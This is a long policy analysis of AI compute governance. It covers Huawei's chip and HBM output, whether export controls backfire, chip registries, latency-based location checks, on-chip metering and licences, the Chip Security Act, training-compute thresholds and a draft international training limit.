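Huawei also plans to get around the EUV ban by stacking two layers of processor circuitry and joining them with copper contacts, a method called hybrid bonding. Epoch AI found that most of the tools for this, including wafer bonders, are free of export controls. Officials have therefore left a highly concentrated stage of the supply chain uncontrolled, since EV Group dominates the market for bonders. Huawei has begun with phone chips, and its first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and run cool. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized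 dies worked, only 12% of the much larger AI dies would. With two layers, about half of the phone chips would work (0.7² = 0.49) but only about 1% of the AI chips (0.12² ≈ 0.014), unless Huawei tested the dies first and stacked only the good ones.

### How SemiAnalysis's estimates compare

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had reached a similar conclusion about HBM in September 2025. They counted 805,000 Ascend chips for that year, almost the same as Epoch AI's 800,000. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

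The two differ more about Huawei's total. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million. Half of those are 950PRs, which use slower memory. SemiAnalysis had mentioned this option but judged it unsuitable for leading models. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's total is 750,000, so the earlier forecast was roughly right about the limit set by HBM but underestimated how many chips Huawei would make with slower memory.

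SemiAnalysis also traced where the processors came from. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the 805,000 chips of 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, needed

2 × 653,000 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies.

The TSMC dies could have covered that whole year twice over, so Huawei's output before 2026 is poor evidence of what SMIC can do. The stock of memory was just as important. BIS put the HBM rule into effect on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of it, as *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) records. The press had been predicting the controls for months. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between announcement and enforcement, according to SemiAnalysis. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses,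 more than Huawei made in 2025.

Patel and colleagues also estimated how much production the HBM controls prevent. They thought that with enough memory for every processor China could make, Huawei would produce over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. By Epoch AI's conversion, 5 million would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of NVIDIA's output. This depends on SMIC having the capacity. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and if half of them work, 10 million dies (two per chip) would take some 21,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. But SMIC's plan for a fivefold increase to 100,000 implies a starting capacity of only about 20,000, in which case the Ascend chips would have taken all of it. The controls have clearly reduced Huawei's output a lot, but 5 million chips is probably near the top of the plausible range.

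### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Tool controls may help build the industry that governments want to hold back. Before the controls, a Chinese fab could buy better machines from ASML or Applied Materials, so Chinese toolmakers had few customers and little chance to learn from real production. A ban gives them customers, and even the fear of a ban can justify investment in domestic tools. If a country expects a cut-off to cost it $40 billion, and could avoid the loss by spending $10 billion on its own tools, the investment is worthwhile once it thinks a cut-off is more than 25% likely. Every new control raises the expected likelihood of a cut-off, even for tools that are still unrestricted.

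Ball (2025), a policy analyst, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the controls have "worked reasonably well" so far, but thinks they made China redouble its investment in chip design and manufacturing. Ball considers a leading-edge Chinese chip industry inevitable and expects that compute governance will then no longer work as a tool of foreign policy. Ball adds that more intrusive measures, such as monitoring built into chips, would give rivals another reason to make their own chips.

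Several developments since 2022 fit the argument. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. SiCarrier, which copies foreign tools, has raised $2.8 billion. Shanghai set up Aishengna in August 2023, ten months after the first American tool controls. In 2024 the third round of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined.

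Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before they were imposed. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan led to a target of making 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, one of the firms whose teams joined Aishengna, has worked on lithography since 2002. In July 2022, three months before the October controls, TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency miner. If Beijing would have spent the money anyway, the controls only made its project harder.

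However, China made only about 16% of the chips it used in 2020, far below its target, partly because its companies preferred foreign products. The controls may have forced those companies to buy Chinese products, which years of government plans had failed to do. The timing is also less clear than either side suggests. Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and began restricting Huawei in 2019, so the fund's second round, in 2019, may already have been a response to American pressure.

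Controls could be worthwhile even if they speed up China's progress in chipmaking. Suppose China would take 20 years to match leading chips if it could buy freely, and 12 years under controls. Controls would then deny China the best chips for 12 years, after which Washington would lose the power to do so. Without controls, Washington would keep that power for 20 years but would not use it. The eight lost years matter only if the United States would need the power more then than it does now. People who expect the most important advances in AI before the mid-2030s have good reason to use it early, and people who expect a longer competition have more reason to save it.

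### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could estimate the effect of export controls by comparing controlled tools with similar uncontrolled ones. If Chinese firms' share of their home market rose from 5% to 20% for controlled tools and from 5% to 15% for uncontrolled ones, the controls would explain about five points of the 15-point rise for controlled tools. China's general drive for self-sufficiency would explain most of the rest.

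The evidence so far is thin. In CSET's figures, China's share jumped in wafer polishers, which Epoch AI lists among the mostly uncontrolled tools for hybrid bonding, but barely changed in lithography, where the controls are strictest. Both facts count against a strong backfire effect. But polishers are much easier to build than lithography machines, and Chinese fabs may have been replacing foreign polishers because they feared new controls. A fair comparison would need tools that are similarly hard to build, and evidence of why buyers switched.

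Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of machines for bonding individual dies to wafers, which are not subject to export controls. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Chinese companies evidently still buy foreign machines when they can, which supports the claim that open trade would take customers from Chinese toolmakers. They may also be stockpiling, which can't be determined from sales figures but could be from a survey of whether the machines are running or in storage.

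The clearest test of whether export controls drove CXMT's expansion into HBM would come if Washington relaxed one control and kept the others. During the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked for looser rules on HBM but not on lithography tools. If South Korean HBM became available again and CXMT kept adding HBM lines at the same pace, the controls probably did not drive the expansion. They probably did if Huawei went back to Samsung and CXMT returned its lines to ordinary memory. The worldwide memory shortage complicates this test because CXMT can currently sell almost any memory it makes, so its choice between products would depend partly on their prices.

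## Judging chip registries, location checks and on-chip monitoring

Under export controls, officials have to infer from customs records and prices where chips have gone. Tracking would let them check. A registry would record who owns each chip, a location check would show roughly where it is, and circuits on the chip could measure or limit the work it does.

### Keeping accounts of chips

A registry would track each AI chip from the packaging plant, where a processor and its memory become a finished chip, until the chip is destroyed. The plant would report an identity number for every working chip, and the designer would report which server maker received it. At each later sale, the seller and the buyer would both file a report so officials could compare the two. The final owner would declare the site where the chip runs and, when it wears out, prove that it was destroyed. Ansari likens this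 to the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium.

A number printed on a circuit board is easy to swap, so a registry needs an identifier built into the chip itself. NVIDIA's H100 already has secret keys fused into it at the factory. Tiny manufacturing differences between chips could also serve as fingerprints, though Ansari thinks this method needs more research.

The number of chips packaged then has to match the number accounted for. In a hypothetical example, plants package 100,000 chips. Owners declare 89,000 at their sites, shippers hold 8,000, and owners have proved that 1,000 were destroyed. The other 2,000 are missing, and their last recorded holder has to explain why.

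Owners can also lie, so inspectors need to visit, but they do not have to count everything. If an owner declares 10,000 chips at a site and 200 of them (2%) are elsewhere, an inspector can pick 150 identity numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

### Finding a chip from the delay of its replies

Between inspections, officials can test a chip's location remotely, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away it can be:

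distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose that a landmark server in Singapore tests a chip that its owner has declared in Johor, just across the strait, and the signed reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most

300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km

away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. So the chip is not in China. It is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs a moment to sign.

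A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, but it could also be in Johor on a busy network. Congestion can only add time, so the operator can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If every reply is slow, officials have a reason to send an inspector.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that NVIDIA would only have to issue an update to its chips' firmware (their built-in software), and that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

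CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". According to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET's researchers also considered satellite positioning, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. They judged that only delay checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks.

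CSET estimates that delay checks can still locate a chip only to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay in fibre. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip boxed in a warehouse cannot reply, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also points out. Location checks do not show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting servers in Johor would pass.

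Officials also need to know where each chip is supposed to be. For example, a reply from Singapore is suspicious if the chip was sold to a university in Brazil, but not if its owner is in Singapore. CSET therefore recommends that one body, such as BIS or a trusted third party, should know the intended location of every chip, however many times it changes hands. In practice this is a registry, though it could be simpler than the full accounts described above.

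### Metering and licences on the chip

On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs and report the total in a signed message. A licence would also give the chip an allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the regulator issued another.

If a regulator permits a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s, each chip gets an allowance of 10²¹ operations. At 35% utilisation an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the allowance lasts about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. The regulator would also need the registry, because a meter on one chip cannot show which other chips worked on the same model.

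Ansari compares three ways engineers have proposed to build this. One design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off a piece of essential circuitry. Using 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest approach adapts the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari thinks it is the weakest against a dishonest owner, because engineers built those counters to find faults.

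Ansari also describes a RAND proposal under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Intel has sold a product that switches on processor features for a fee, so the commercial side of the idea is not new, but enforcing the licence against an owner with physical access to the chip would be.

### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table covers the mechanisms most closely related to tracking.

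| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Searching customs data for diverted chips | Currently deployable |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by the chip, and off-switches | Requires R&D |
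| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The rating for software location checks now looks too low. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations on H100s, and NVIDIA now has a product in use, so a basic version is currently deployable by Ansari's definitions. The ratings for metering and chip-enforced licences seem about right, since neither main design had reached a physical prototype.

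Someone with enough skill, money and access to the hardware may defeat any of these mechanisms. Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, and not expect chips that are impossible to tamper with. Cheating should cost a company more than complying. If a state tampers with its own chips, inspectors should be able to find traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, takes the same approach.

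### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025 NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for its customers. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

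Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists what NVIDIA left open, including the start date, the chips covered and what happens to a customer that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, which excludes older H100s and H200s. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI estimates the company will make in 2026. The customers it applies to already have to give NVIDIA their names. The announcement does not cover resellers, who are more likely to smuggle chips than established cloud companies are.

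Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first version required controlled AI chips to have a security mechanism before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act and a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last they needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though it had not by 4 December.

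The act would let the Commerce Department choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring. CSET found inventory tools not secure enough to qualify. It suggests letting companies try different methods at first, but only those that meet all four of its tests. An understaffed agency could satisfy the act with spreadsheets and signed declarations from owners, and a smuggler's front company can already provide roughly the same documents.

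For most of 2026 the industry disputed whether tracking was possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the opposite. Foster has nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November is better evidence and leaves little doubt that a basic check can be done. It is still uncertain how well such checks work when owners try to falsify the results.

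### Who has to cooperate

| | Firms that must cooperate | States that can compel them | How a buyer could do without | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Packaging plants and designers, then every seller and owner | Taiwan and the United States, then each country on the route | Buy chips sold before the registry opened | Factories shipped more chips than owners can show |
| Location checks | Designers and server operators; owners must keep chips connected | United States | Use chips too old for the check, or another maker's | More chips stop replying |
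| Metering and licences | Designers and foundries | United States and Taiwan | Use older chips or another maker's | Developers release models that needed more compute than their meters recorded |

Chip registries, location checks and on-chip monitoring all depend on a few makers building a feature into their chips. When NVIDIA puts a key and a firmware routine into a chip design, every buyer of that chip gets them, including buyers who would never have asked for them. If fifty firms designed comparable AI chips, officials would have to persuade or compel all fifty, and some would advertise chips without the feature.

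Manufacturing speed matters much less. If foundries halved their cycle time, NVIDIA's chips would still leave the factory with the same keys and firmware. Faster production would even help, because chips with the feature would outnumber the old ones sooner. Long build times still help a registry, but long design times delay any feature that needs a new circuit until the next generation of chips.

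Location checks and metering depend less on resellers and freight firms than a registry does. A registry needs truthful reports from these firms, which are the ones that have been diverting chips. A location check relies instead on the designer's firmware and a working connection, so it can contradict a false report. This is a good reason to build registries and location checks together.

### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

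Barnett attributes the difference to where the chips are. New AI chips all come from a small number of fabs, which depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machines. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres, few enough for an official to visit every one. A new chip can also get its key and its first registry entry before it leaves the factory.

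Chips already sold are spread among thousands of owners, and smuggled ones have left no formal records for investigators to follow. Governments that expect a future ban might stockpile chips in secret, and most would refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors. Barnett adds a difficulty that applies only between states. A government may know that it has no hidden chips, but its rivals must be able to verify that too.

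Tracking chips is easier for now because large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI compute. Barnett expects more chips to end up outside them unless governments act, and thinks that wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to account for chips when tracking starts late. Investigators have been asking about the company's chips since 2024, and its lawyers have not finished counting them.

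A firmware update could add location checks to some existing chips, since the H100 has the necessary hardware. But the owner has to install the update, and an owner who is hiding chips has no reason to, so it would mostly confirm the locations of chips that were not in doubt.

### How many chips would stay untracked

Ansari's timeline for on-chip mechanisms comes from earlier research, which estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them and that wide deployment would take about 4 more years. This timeline can be used to estimate what share of chips were made before a rule takes effect. If the total ever made grows by a factor of g each year, those chips are 1/gⁿ of the total n years later.

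The table starts from an estimated stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's 2026 output equals about 23 million, which would be half of everything it has ever made if its cumulative total doubles each year, or two-thirds if it triples. That puts the total between 35 million and 46 million. The table leaves out other makers, and its growth factors are assumptions.

After d years of development, 40 × gᵈ million H100-equivalents exist without the feature. The table then supposes that every new chip has it.

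| Assumed growth factor g | Untracked after 18 months' development | Untracked after 4 years' development | Untracked share 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 59 million | 114 million | 35% |
| 2 | 113 million | 640 million | 6% |
| 3 | 208 million | 3.2 billion | 1% |

The middle row is the most plausible, because Epoch AI's forecast of nearly 100 million H100-equivalents from NVIDIA in 2028 implies annual growth by a factor of a little over 2. The final share is the same whether development takes 18 months or 4 years, but the slower case leaves almost six times as many chips untracked (2²·⁵ ≈ 5.7).

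Most of the untracked chips would sit in data centres that officials know about. But if 1% were in unknown locations, that would be 1.1 million to 6.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 11 to 64 clusters of 100,000.

The table is also generous in supposing that designers switch all at once. Suppose instead that a quarter of new chips have the feature in the first year, half in the second, three-quarters in the third and all of them in the fourth. With g = 2 and the initial stock counted as 1, the four years add 1, 2, 4 and 8, of which 0.75, 1, 1 and 0 are untracked. The untracked share is then

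(1 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) ÷ 16 ≈ 23%,

nearly four times as high. Requiring the feature in every new design from a fixed date would therefore do more good than speeding up the spread of one voluntary product.

These delays apply to mechanisms that need new circuits. If BIS opened a registry of new chips at the end of 2027, about 80 million H100-equivalents would predate it at g = 2, compared with as many as 640 million that would predate on-chip metering.

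### Whether the manufacturing window closes first

Ansari estimates that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take six to eight years or more in total. Work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for governments to require the mechanisms until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, fast development would finish roughly in time, and slow development would finish about three years too late. In the optimistic scenario, even slow development would finish about a year before the deadline.

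The warning is reasonable, but the two dates are scenarios. The earlier one assumes two separate developments, restricted countries building their own fabs and developers learning to train large models on scattered chips. Scattered training would make big clusters a less reliable sign of a training run without changing the number of chipmakers, so a meter on every chip would become more useful.

Evidence on the fabs points towards the later date. Huawei is making less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA this year, and even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, its 2030 output would be less than a fifth of what NVIDIA is forecast to make in 2028. Leverage would also fade gradually. If makers outside the scheme supplied a tenth of new compute, the untracked share of total compute would settle near a tenth. That would be bad for a treaty, though an agency chasing smugglers could tolerate it.

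A treaty that includes China cannot rely only on the concentration of chip production elsewhere. Chinese fabs already make AI chips, and the US cannot require meters in those chips, so the treaty would need Beijing's consent from the start, whatever TSMC's market share. Ansari's advice to governments suits both cases. They should fund research on the immature mechanisms without passing laws that assume those mechanisms exist, and agree on registry standards now.

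### Objections and replies

Buyers as well as sellers have security worries. After the Chip Security Act appeared, Chinese authorities questioned whether NVIDIA's chips were safe to use, and NVIDIA replied that they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that delay checks need neither and that the act does not call for them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, adds that a software update introduces no new hardware vulnerabilities. Both replies hold for location checks, although new software can have flaws. Neither holds for chip-enforced licences, since a licence that stops a chip when it expires is a kill switch by design. Supporters of tracking would do well to argue for location checks and chip-enforced licences separately.

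The privacy risk depends largely on what the mechanism reports. A delay check reveals a rough location and little about the work, while metering and workload records could expose a company's research plans or a government's military projects. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That seems wise after NVIDIA's dealings with BIS over Megaspeed. Sealed processors could in theory confirm that an owner obeyed a rule without showing the data, but Ansari thinks that perfect privacy and perfect verification will always conflict.

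Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. Remote disablement would let one government switch off another country's data centres, and Ansari expects importing states to reject it whatever its technical merits. The IAEA, the usual model, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor. One proposal would require several governments' approval before a chip's licence can lapse or a large training run can start, but nobody has worked out the details. Location checks are less intrusive, though Fleet Intelligence still gives BIS a way to audit cloud companies in countries whose governments had no say in it.

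The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that the act would reduce its members' exports. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told Congress that reliable verification would instead speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts. The three companies develop location-tracking technology and would profit from the act, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Neither side has published an estimate of the sales at stake.

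The losses would probably be small at present, because a foreign cloud company that dislikes tracking has no untracked chip of similar quality to buy, and NVIDIA can sell whatever it makes to someone else while memory is short. Both conditions could end. If a rival outside American control offered a comparable chip without tracking, every customer who objected to tracking could switch to it, and NVIDIA would have a strong reason to ask Congress to drop the requirement.

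## Judging training thresholds, reporting duties and licences

Training thresholds and licences apply to developers whose chips are already in place, so a government does not need to know where the chips came from. Current laws therefore depend very little on how chips are made, unlike proposals to limit training worldwide, which depend on it heavily.

### The lines now in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

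Two American states set the training threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In both states the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

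President Biden had used the 10²⁶ figure in an October 2023 executive order, which also made companies report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these laws requires a licence. A developer adds up its own operations and works out whether it is over the line. To carry out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation, it needs

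10²⁶ ÷ (90 × 86,400 s × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 37,000 H100s.

Their servers would draw about 47 megawatts before cooling. The EU's threshold corresponds to 3,700 H100s and about 5 megawatts. Few companies can assemble the larger cluster, and none could easily do it unnoticed, so officials know which companies to ask.

### How fast a fixed line ages

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Over two years that is a factor of 36, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below even the EU's line. The cluster shrinks too:

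37,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 1,000 H100s for 90 days.

That is just above the 760-H100 threshold in the American remote-access rule of November 2026. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest rates that Barnett collected.

| Efficiency gain per year | H100s needed today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 37,000 | 12,000 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| 6 times | 37,000 | 6,200 | 1,000 | 170 |
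| 60 times | 37,000 | 620 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

The bottom row is a poor basis for planning, but the spread makes it hard to write a schedule of future cuts into law. Progress also comes in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A regulator can allow for steady gains, but a jump that large might come with little warning.

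### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the clearest sign so far that capable models are falling below the thresholds. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that the company's count includes reinforcement learning, so the low figure does not come from leaving out that stage.

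McCandlish said that a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest could still be above the line, as a reply to the forum post points out. Training one such model makes a company a frontier developer under California's law, though many of the duties apply only to the models over the line. Anthropic also says it trains more efficiently than its rivals but admits that it cannot see their figures. However, the company is asking for a rule that it expects to cover more of its own models, which makes a self-serving motive less likely.

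McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude took. If specialists who follow the company closely got this wrong, a regulator cannot expect to enforce a threshold using outside estimates. It needs the developer's records and a way to check them.

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would help only for a limited time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it offsets the tenfold reduction in log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. If it improves threefold a year, this takes 25 months.

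Some researchers would measure the model instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls as models improve, whether through chips or algorithms. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

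Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses for reasoning after training ends. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several jurisdictions assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning as an alternative.

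### Checking who rents the chips

Many developers rent their compute, so a government can also ask cloud providers to watch for large training runs. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. The proposed reporting requirement was based on the order that President Trump later revoked.

A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. From the number of chips and the time, it can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. Distinguishing training from other work requires more information, but training needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, and the provider can measure that traffic because it owns the network.

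These checks work well while large training runs need clusters that few providers can offer. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 37,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $240 million, and only the largest providers have that many chips to spare. Renting 1,000 H100s for the same period costs about $6.5 million, and many small providers could supply them.

These checks depend on concentration among cloud providers. New foundries would make no difference if the chips still went to the same few data-centre owners, but the checks could fail if ownership spread, even with TSMC's position unchanged. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting, to keep the hardware in a few large data centres. Small buyers would lose some independence, and the policy would not address a developer that owns its data centres and has no provider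 to report it.

### Permission to train

Reporting duties let a government learn about a training run but not stop one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would give governments that power. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, audits and on-site evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast they could use new models to build the next ones, and include some means of pacing the frontier as a whole.

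Parekh explains that under this plan a government agency could block an internal training run as well as a product release, and calls the result close to a licence to train. Companies would assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins. Under the speed limit, they would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve its successor, while Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait.

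In September Amodei suggested pacing AI either by capping the compute that companies spend on capabilities research or by blocking models that reach a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers the second option, because developers can move faster if they make their models safer. Parekh notes that this option also avoids directly reducing chip demand.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The size of a training run, however, is known in advance. An agency could use both measures, choosing which runs to examine by their compute and deciding whether they may continue by testing the models during training. It would still have to set the compute threshold low enough to include efficient developers, so Anthropic's disclosure matters for this plan too.

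Another approach is to look at how a company uses all its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every workload in GPU-hours, by purpose, and publish the totals. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They think that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging, but that extra audits could keep the error to about 6%. The method does not depend on a fixed threshold of operations, though someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities research.

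Plans for training thresholds, reporting duties and licences all rely on a small number of developers whose offices and records a government can reach. A government would need to know about chip production only to catch a company that trained a model without reporting it.

### A limit that binds every country

Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that China is the obstacle but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two is enough, domestic rules may suffice.

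Scher and colleagues wrote a draft of such an agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and they accept that the political will does not yet exist. Their draft has the United States and China leading a coalition under these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
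| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training run | More than 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many are public and nobody could withdraw them, so the draft lets people keep running them and restricts only further training. For a training run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing.

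This limit, like any between rivals, has to deal with undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold for such agreements as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and all compute above it has to be verified. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

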